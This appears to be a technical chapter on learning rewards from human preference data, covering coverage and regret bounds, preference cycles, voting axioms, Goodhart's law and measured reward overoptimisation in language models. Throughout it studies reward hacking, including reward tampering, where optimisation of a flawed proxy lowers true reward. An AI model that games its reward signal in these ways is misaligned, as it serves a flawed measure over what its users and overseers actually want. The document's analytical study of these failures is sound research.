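Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison from the base policy, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

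| Pair | Share of pairs | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers of the same type | 51.2% | 512 |
| A and B | 46.8% | 468 |
| A and C | 1.2% | 12 |
| B and C | 0.8% | 8 |

Only about 20 of the 1,000 comparisons involve C. If people find C persuasive and choose according to the proxy rewards (1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C), the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 0.10 between A and B and about 0.56 between A and C.

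Now suppose people recognise the harm and choose in line with the true rewards (1, 0 and −5). The proxy reward is then wrong only about C. It ranks 2% of pairs in the wrong order, and its average loss is 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the true reward. The proxy looks good by both measures, but the policy that maximises it always gives C and has a regret of 6, the largest possible.

Twenty comparisons would be enough to rule out this proxy, however. If the people comparing answers recognise the harm, there is a 92% chance that C loses every comparison it appears in, and the fitted reward then puts it far below A and B. The real danger comes from much rarer answers. If the base policy gave C once in 100,000 answers, there would be a 98% chance that none of the 1,000 comparisons included it. Its fitted reward would then depend entirely on which features it shared with other answers. Training could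 still make C much more likely. With β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base policy, at 0.1, a one-point advantage in fitted reward would raise the odds of C against A from 1 in 60,000 to more than 1 in 3.

### When low training error gives low regret

Zhu and colleagues prove that more data does not always fix this. They construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above one. On the same problem, a method that penalises actions that the data covers poorly has regret that shrinks like 1/√n.

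A simpler case fails in a similar way. Suppose answer D is one point worse than A, and people compare it with A exactly once, however large the rest of the data set is. D has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes D's reward as high as the limits allow, and the optimised policy always gives D. Only one comparison in n is affected, so the average training error goes to zero as n grows, but the chance of choosing the wrong answer stays at 27%.

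Low error does guarantee low regret when coverage is good. Let e = r̂ − r\* be the error in the fitted reward, π̂ the best policy for the fitted reward and π\* the best policy for the true one. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π\* on r̂,

regret ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π\*[e]

Adding a constant to e changes nothing, so take its average under the base policy π₀ to be zero, and let ε be its root-mean-square size under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of e under any policy π is at most ε√(1 + χ²(π‖π₀)), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

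regret ≤ ε [√(1 + χ²(π̂‖π₀)) + √(1 + χ²(π\*‖π₀))]

In the example, the square root is 1.29 for the policy that always gives A and 10 for the policy that always gives C. The proxy's error is 7 on C and zero elsewhere, so ε is about 0.70. The bound is therefore 0.70 × 11.29 = 7.9, which is fairly close to the actual regret of 6. To guarantee a regret below 0.5, the developer would need ε below 0.044. If C had a base probability of 1 in 100,000, ε would have to be below 0.0016, which would take roughly 800 times as many comparisons because error falls like 1/√n. A developer can also make the bound small by keeping the optimised policy close to the base policy in chi-squared divergence.

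*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage argument of this kind to bound regret in terms of prediction error. In its setting, people give numerical ratings, and the developer can fit either the ratings or the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Taking differences cancels anything that shifts all the ratings for a prompt equally, such as a lenient rater. When the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate rewards, the error due to noisy ratings shrinks as the total number of ratings grows, but another part of the bound shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Rating many answers to the same few prompts is therefore a poor substitute for covering more prompts. For linear rewards, neither method is always better, because taking differences removes bias but can increase variance.

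### Choosing which answers to compare

The developer can choose which answers to compare instead of drawing pairs at random from the base policy. Zhu and colleagues point out that their bound suggests choosing the two answers whose difference in features is least well covered by past comparisons. In the three-answer example, this would mean more comparisons involving C. If 500 of the 1,000 comparisons were between A and C and the other 500 between A and B, the standard error for the difference between A and C would fall from 0.56 to 0.10.

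To do this, the developer needs examples of C, and finding one takes about 100 samples from the base policy, or 100,000 in the harder case, where C is rarer. Sampling is much cheaper than human judgement, but someone still has to notice which samples are unusual. Alternatively, the developer can collect comparisons in rounds, using answers from the partly trained policy. As training makes C more common, it appears in more comparisons, and the developer can correct C's reward in the next fit. However, this works only if people recognise that C is bad. If 73% of them prefer it to A, the extra comparisons give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

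### Preferences that no reward reproduces

Suppose three people rank three answers to a question of opinion.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose that, of three annotators, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No reward can agree with all three majorities in this **Condorcet cycle**, because it would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the Bradley-Terry version. The log-odds of each majority preference are log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, around the cycle. To match them, the reward differences r(X) − r(Y), r(Y) − r(Z) and r(Z) − r(X) would need the same sum, but they always sum to zero.

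Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts 50% for every comparison. Its average log loss is 0.69, while a model that predicted the correct two-thirds for each pair would achieve 0.64. More data cannot close this gap. Optimising the fitted reward also leaves the base policy's odds among the three answers unchanged.

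Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) that, barring ties, a reward that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. In a simulation with three answers, which drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. For n answers and at least three people who each pick a ranking at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. A bound of the same form holds when some answers are more popular than others, provided their popularity weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

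This last condition matters in practice. If the highest weight is ten times the lowest, a person still prefers the least popular answer to the most popular one about 9% of the time, which is unrealistic for a question with one correct answer and many absurd ones. The theorem also covers cycles anywhere among the n answers, and a cycle among poor answers does little harm if one good answer beats them all. But under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues find that such a winner becomes unlikely as n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability falls as n^(−1/2) with three people and n^(−2/3) with five.

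### Replacing the reward with a game

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method in 2024 that needs no reward, called Nash learning from human feedback. The developer trains a model to predict P(y ≻ y′), the share of people who prefer y to y′, and then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The game is symmetric, so a Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the three-person cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave X would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always gave Z.

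Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. Otherwise the policy mixes several answers, which they see as an advantage because minority preferences keep some influence. Their analysis ignores the penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is reasonable when that penalty is very small.

The two methods can disagree even when there is no cycle. In an example from the same paper, two people rank the answers X, Y, Z and three people rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others three to two, so the Nash policy always gives Z. The Bradley-Terry fit puts X about 0.3 above Z and Y about 1.2 below Z, so the reward-based policy gives X. Bradley-Terry favours X because everyone prefers it to Y. When people compare all pairs equally often, its ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule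 that orders candidates by their average position. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, since nobody ranks X last but two of the five people rank Z last.

The Nash method does not solve the coverage problem, because the developer must predict a preference for every pair of answers, and without the Bradley-Terry assumption, comparisons of A with B and of B with C no longer determine the preference between A and C. The method also doesn't correct mistaken raters. If 73% of people prefer the harmful answer C to A, and even more prefer it to B, the Nash policy always gives C.

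### Which voting axioms a reward model can satisfy

Social choice theorists study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and they test voting rules against simple requirements called axioms. Two of these axioms apply naturally to reward models. **Pareto optimality** requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. **Pairwise majority consistency** requires the reward to rank answers as the majority does whenever the majority's preferences between pairs of answers form a ranking without cycles.

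*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward is linear in fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting and its broad generalisations can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even if each person's preferences are also linear in those features. Violating Pareto optimality means that the fitted model can give the higher reward to an answer that every person considers worse.

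Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with a one-rater example. The two features are technical detail and courtesy, and the rater gives courtesy twice the weight of detail. Answer P has features (1, 0), Q has (0, 0) and R has (−0.1, 0.1). The rater scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so prefers R to Q. The fitted reward is linear, and its weight vector must have length 1. P is seven to eight times as far from Q and R as they are from each other, and almost all of that difference is in detail, so the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on detail, at about (0.998, 0.055). With those weights R scores −0.09 and Q scores 0, which reverses the rater's preference. With several raters, the example needs no explicit limit on the weights, because the loss on comparisons where raters disagree already penalises large weights.

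Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models. It can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the network's parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. Their counterexamples get larger as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The proofs establish that failures exist, but not how often they occur.

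Hollender and Kraiczy also find that linear rewards always satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in every direction of feature space equally often, and at least two raters have different preferences. Each rater's loss then depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle to that rater's weights. If a reward contradicts a unanimous preference, turning its weight vector towards that preference lowers every rater's loss, so that reward cannot be the best fit. The guarantee extends to answers that nobody compared. But it can fail if the lengths of the differences vary with direction, and majority consistency can fail even under these conditions. Uniformity is also unrealistic when real answers occupy a small part of a space with hundreds of dimensions, although developers can approach it by choosing and reweighting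 comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest this mainly for training on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, with each principle treated as a voter. Unanimity is much more common among three principles than among thousands of people.

Richer features may also make a reward model worse. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish answers between which people have a preference, and the other from preferences that no reward can reproduce. More detailed features reduce the first part, but they can increase the second by revealing cycles in the preferences that coarser features would hide. In experiments on synthetic data and three real data sets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The likely explanation is finite data or imperfect training, because with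 unlimited data and perfect fitting, a sufficiently flexible model could ignore the extra features and do no worse than before.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can rank the answer with value 1 first. They therefore let each answer's reward deviate from the linear formula, and use a linear programme to find the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. If the majority preferences form cycles, they first drop enough of those preferences to break them. The deviations are available only for answers in the data set, so a developer could apply only the linear part to new answers. A second version therefore also penalises errors made by the linear part alone.

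The test data came from groups of five people who had each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. Fitted to 500 topics at a time, the linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 17.5% of all unanimous and majority preferences, and 2.2% of the unanimous ones. The second version of the method reversed 1.4% of all these preferences and 0.4% of the unanimous ones. However, both rewards were tested on the same rankings used to fit them, with 768 features for 2,000 statements, so these results do not establish that the method would do better on new answers.

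## Why optimising an approximate reward can lower the true one

A proxy reward can match the true reward on nearly all of the base policy's answers, and training on it can still produce a bad policy, because training changes which answers the policy gives. The true reward often rises at first and falls later, so a developer who checks the results early sees only the improvement.

### The three-answer example under stronger optimisation

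In the three-answer example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2, but the true reward of C is −5. At β = 1.4, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base probabilities of A, B and C by 2.04, 1 and 4.17. Dividing the resulting weights of 1.226, 0.390 and 0.042 by their sum gives the second row of the table.

| β | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from base |
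|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.740 | 0.235 | 0.025 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.826 | 0.073 | 0.102 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.520 | 0.006 | 0.473 | 1.47 | −1.85 | 1.73 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −5 | 4.61 |

The proxy reward rises with every row. The true reward peaks at about 0.61 near β = 1.4, then falls back to 0.55 at β = 0.74 and to zero at β = 0.40. With any weaker penalty, a chatbot that always evaded the question would earn a higher true reward.

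The average true reward rises at first because A replaces B. C more than doubles between the first two rows, but it starts so low that this lowers the average by only 0.08, while the growth of A raises it by 0.14. Later, almost no B is left, so C can grow only by replacing A. Each percentage point that moves from A to C lowers the average by 0.06.

A short calculation gives the turning point. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimisation. As t increases, log π(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E[r], where r is the proxy reward. The average of any function f under the policy therefore changes at the rate

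Σ π(y) f(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = Cov(f, r)

with the covariance taken under the current policy. If f is the proxy reward itself, this is a variance, which is never negative, so the proxy reward cannot fall. If f is the true reward, the covariance is 0.16 at the base policy, zero at the peak and −0.52 at β = 0.5. A developer who measures how well the two rewards correlate on the base policy's answers learns only the initial slope.

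This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Overoptimisation means training past the point where the true reward peaks. Reward hacking is a broader term that also covers cases in which the true reward never rose. Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which the system interferes with whatever produces the reward signal, such as a sensor or a memory register.

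### Proxies that can never mislead

A developer might settle for a proxy that leaves things out, as long as raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this wish into a definition. Two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂ are **hackable** relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

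J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are **unhackable**. Two rewards are unhackable if they rank all policies the same way, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable pairs over the set of all stochastic policies.

The reason is that expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Start from a policy that gives every action some probability. A small step from its occupancy measure, in any direction that the flow equations permit, leads to the occupancy measure of another policy. Now take the part of each reward function that lies along the permitted directions. If this part is zero for one of them, that reward gives every policy the same return. Otherwise scale both parts to length 1 and call them g₁ and g₂. If g₁ = g₂, the rewards rank all policies alike. If not,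 take a small step in the direction g₁ − g₂. The first return changes in proportion to

g₁·(g₁ − g₂) = 1 − g₁·g₂ > 0

and the second in proportion to

g₂·(g₁ − g₂) = g₁·g₂ − 1 < 0

The new policy is better on one reward and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable. The same argument works for any set of policies that includes a small region around some policy. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, therefore does not make the pair unhackable.

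An imperfect proxy can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Suppose the chatbot must always give the same answer, so its only policies are always A, always B and always C, and the proxy is 1 for A and 0 for both B and C. This proxy doesn't distinguish B from C, but it never reverses the true ranking, so the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair. If the chatbot may randomise, a policy that gives A 70% of the time and C 30% beats the base policy on this proxy by 0.70 to 0.60, but its true reward is −0.80.

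Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any finite set of policies containing at least two with different occupancy measures, there is a second, non-trivial reward function such that the pair is unhackable on that set. They gradually change the original reward function into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. At some point during this change, two policies must tie before any pair has reversed order, and the reward function at that point is the second one.

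Finding a useful unhackable proxy is harder, as the paper's example of a cleaning robot shows. The owner values three clean rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer.

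Skalse and colleagues say that the definition is arguably too strict, and the three-answer example supports them. Suppose the proxy scores C at −4 instead of −5 and is otherwise correct. The best policy for both the proxy and the true reward is always to give A. The pair is still hackable, because a mixture of 82% A and 18% C scores 0.10 on the proxy and −0.08 on the true reward, while always giving B scores zero on both. The definition ignores how small the loss is and whether training would ever move between those two policies. It is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which a system trained on the proxy is unlikely to discover. Even a badly hackable proxy may do no damage in practice. In a 2022 experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues trained agents on hand-built faulty proxies in nine settings, and reward hacking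 occurred in five.

So the theorem rules out any general guarantee that optimising an imperfect proxy is safe, but it does not give the size of the loss in true reward, which depends on the path training takes and where it stops.

### Why the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall in true reward geometrically. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. If a policy takes one step and chooses among three answers, A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each answer. Each reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest inside the polytope. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

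For an example of a path that turns, suppose that C is mediocre rather than harmful, with a true reward of 0.5, and that the starting policy gives each answer a third of the time. Adding a constant to a reward has no effect here, so we can subtract each reward's mean. The proxy's direction is then (0, −1, 1), the true reward's is (0.5, −0.5, 0), and the angle between them is 60°.

Steepest ascent on the proxy first moves probability from B to C and leaves A's probability unchanged. C has a higher true reward than B, so the expected true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.67. When B's probability reaches zero, the path meets an edge of the triangle, and the proxy can then rise only by moving probability along that edge from A to C. C has a lower true reward than A, so the expected true reward falls back to 0.50 while the expected proxy reward rises from 1.67 to 2.

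In a larger polytope the path may meet many faces. At each one it turns to the steepest direction that stays inside the polytope, and the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls. Later segments therefore point further from the proxy reward's direction, which makes the true reward more likely to fall. A fall is less likely if the angle between the two rewards is small.

With C back at −5, the angle is 141°, and a path that starts from equal probabilities lowers the true reward from the first step. In the table, the true reward rises first because the base policy rarely gives C and the covariance weights each answer by its current probability. The angle weights all answers equally, so a sample of the base policy's answers gives a poor estimate of it.

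### Stopping early

Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the current segment of the path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it is at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction. The true reward must rise as long as this sum is below 90°. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule: stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector)

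In the triangle with the mediocre C, the vector (0, −1, 1) has length 1.41, so with θ = 60° the threshold is 1.22. The path gains 1.41 per unit of distance on its first segment and 0.71 on its second. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops the path at the edge, where the true reward peaks.

If the developer's bound on the angle is correct, the true reward never falls under this rule. If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling along the path, as it does in steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. If the developer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as without the rule.

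The rule can stop too early because it has to work for every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. Even if the proxy in the triangle were exactly right, the rule would stop at a reward of 1.67, although 2 was available.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the explanation and the rule by computer on four families of small MDPs: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip over, random MDPs with up to 512 states, and trees. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and mixed them to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They also varied the discount factor and the share of rewards set to zero, and optimised each proxy at a range of strengths. The true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

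That figure depends on how the rewards and environments were sampled, and it counts drops of any size, so it does not estimate how often reward hacking happens in deployed systems. It does show that the effect can occur without a specially constructed example. The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when the proxy was close to the true reward. Training a language model this way would be harder, since the developer would need to estimate occupancy measures and a bound on the angle.

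### Rare answers with enormous errors

A language model can produce a vast number of answers, and the proxy's error may be enormous on a few of them. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the protection a KL penalty gives depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a value above t falls as t grows. A tail is **heavy** if it eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. For example, a tail that falls as 1/t² is heavy, while the normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

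Suppose a policy gives answers with an error above one million with probability p = 0.0001 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. If the base probability of such answers is q, the move costs

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

| | Tail falls as 1/t² | Tail falls as exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability q | 10⁻¹² | exp(−1,000,000) |
| Gain in proxy reward | at least 100 | at least 100 |
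| KL divergence | 0.0017 | about 100 |

With the heavy tail, a penalty coefficient β of 50,000 would still leave the move profitable. The new policy differs from the base policy in one answer out of 10,000, so its true reward is hardly any better, unless the true reward of those few answers is itself extreme. (The chi-squared divergence of the same move is about 10,000.)

If the error threshold rises to ten million and p falls to 0.00001, the gain is still at least 100. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls to about 0.0002, because the logarithm grows slowly while p shrinks tenfold. With the exponential tail, it stays at about 100. Repeating this step gives the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues: if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They call it catastrophic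 Goodhart when such a policy has no more true reward than the base policy. If the tail is light, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average proxy reward.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, both the reward and the KL divergence would grow large. They worry more about developers adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target, because the policy can then gain most by making its rare exploits more extreme.

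### When the error depends on the true reward

In the example with A, B and C, the proxy has no large errors (7 at most), but the true reward still falls to −5 because the error is concentrated on the worst answer. Theorems that guarantee a good outcome when the error has light tails rule out this case by assuming that the error is independent of the true reward.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimisation as keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores and making that fraction ever smaller. When the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, the result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, because a heavier tail makes it more likely that an extreme proxy score comes from an extreme error. If the true reward and the error are both normal, the average true reward of the remaining options keeps rising.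 If the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, that average levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, such as one whose density falls as 1/t⁴, the average rises and then falls back to the average across all options.

When errors follow a power law, a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and true reward is roughly enough to choose the top 14% of options safely. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

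If the proxy's error is not independent of the true reward, optimising the proxy can lower the true reward without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true reward, but has a slightly heavier tail when the true reward is lower. Selecting more and more strongly for the proxy then drives the average true reward towards minus infinity.

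| Theorem | Needs independence of error and true reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 1 and 3 (heavy-tailed proxy reward) | No | Some policies have a huge proxy reward and almost no KL divergence |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2 (light tail) | No | A small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average |
| Kwa and colleagues, 4 (light tails, KL penalty) | Yes | True reward grows without limit as β falls, if it has no upper bound |
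| Kwa and colleagues, 5 (heavy-tailed error, selection) | Yes | True reward returns to the base average |
| Kwa and colleagues, 6 (very light-tailed error, selection) | Yes | True reward grows without limit, if it has no upper bound |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 1 to 5 (various tails, selection) | Yes | Depends on the tail |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 6 (heavy-tailed error, selection) | No | True reward can fall without limit |

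If the proxy's error is not independent of the true reward, stricter selection on the proxy can stop raising the true reward, even when the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails. The true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a large positive error on an answer in that range, so the true reward of the selected answers cannot get beyond about 1, however strict the selection.

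Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options with a proxy score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is close to

m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The numerator a + c is the covariance between the true reward and the proxy. If the two are positively correlated before selection, stronger selection therefore keeps raising the true reward. In the second case, the true reward is exponentially distributed, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors occur mostly when the true reward is small. Selection then pushes the true reward towards zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the results for independent errors.

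Real systems may create this kind of dependence by changing their surroundings. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, users' stated preferences drift towards content they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommendation algorithms, the correlation between proxy and true satisfaction was 0.8. The candidate with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the candidates was 56,539.

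### Measurements in language models

Most experiments on language models substitute a large "gold" reward model for the true reward. Researchers train smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimise a policy against a proxy and score the results with the gold model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in 2022. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), they found that gold reward first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then declined. Karwowski and colleagues note that the decline was milder for larger reward models and larger data sets.

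Later work found the same curve in methods without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods also degrade as the KL divergence grows. In methods that do use a reward model, repeatedly retraining it on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

Aouad and colleagues measured how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward out of N, for values of N up to 8,192. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew roughly as √log M, a form they also derive from an information bound. This 500-fold increase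 in M raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fits about equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO to train policies to write stories rather than select among existing answers. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge model picked the better one, and the policy learned from that choice. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge that the researchers had trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out story pairs.

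When a policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before each verdict, its gold rating peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, then fell to 501 by step 460. Another policy, trained with a version of the judge from before the judge's specialised training, had a gold rating of 542 at that step. The better judge led to a higher peak but a lower final rating.

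Accuracy on a fixed test was also a poor guide to which judge to train with. At every size, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But training with the verdict-only judges led to the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference. All these ratings come from a learned judge, and a limited check with a different one was inconclusive.

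Human ratings are available for gentler optimisation. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, reweight a fixed pool of items towards those with high proxy scores and predict the gain in human rating at KL divergence d as

A√d + Bd

Here A is √2 times the covariance between human rating and proxy score, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. B corrects for the curve bending as d grows. A and B were estimated from 30% of the items in data containing ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and the prediction was tested on the rest. The two-term formula predicted the gain better than the first term alone for d up to 0.10. In a test with actual DPO training, using scores from a reward model, the gain was about half the idealised one.

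In the three-answer example, A is 0.44 and B is −0.53 under the base policy. At β = 1.4, the formula predicts a gain in true reward of 0.08, and the actual gain is 0.06. At β = 0.5, where d is 0.38 and outside the tested range, the formula predicts a gain of 0.07, but the true reward falls by 0.23.

These curves don't directly show whether reward-model errors have heavy tails. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked roughly normal for the smaller model on random text and for the larger one on text from a chatbot. The results for the larger model on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03,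 so a KL penalty would easily have prevented it.

The evidence therefore favours light tails, though it comes from small models and an incomplete search, and it concerns rewards rather than errors. The close fit that Aouad and colleagues found indirectly supports light tails, since they derived their law from normally distributed gold rewards. If the tails are light, heavy-tailed error cannot explain why gold reward falls in so many experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and true reward, with large errors tending to occur on bad answers, as in the three-answer example. They expect heavy tails to matter more for other kinds of reward, such as the profits of a trading system, where the true reward is heavy-tailed and capping it would make the system ignore very large gains and losses.

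## How much information a safe objective needs

A designer could try to prevent overoptimisation by writing a more complete objective. Whether this is practical depends on how much harm an omission does and how much information a safe objective must contain.

### Objectives that omit something

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare designing an objective to drafting a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, some terms are too costly to enforce, and the parties expect to learn relevant facts later. They conclude that designers should plan for objectives that will always be partly wrong.

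In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what an optimiser does to the things its designer leaves out of the objective. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

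If the optimiser settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a content recommender affects two goods, engagement E and users' well-being W. Because attention is limited, E + W can be at most 4. True utility is 10 − 2^(−E) − 2^(−W), so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The proxy is E alone.

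| Engagement E | Well-being W | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.00 |

Utility rises at first because engagement was scarce, then falls faster and faster. How far it falls depends on how low well-being can go. If well-being cannot go below 1, the recommender stops at a utility of 9.38, which is higher than at the start. If well-being can fall to −6, the recommender stops at a utility of −54.

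The main theorem generalises this. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a bounded set. Then for any incomplete proxy and any u, optimisation ends with utility at or below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. In the example, a utility of at least zero requires W to be at least −3.3, and therefore E to be at most 7.3. Any recommender that pushes E beyond 7.3 makes utility negative, whatever route it takes. Boundedness matters because if utility were E + W, every trade would be one for one and an optimiser that wasted nothing would do no harm.

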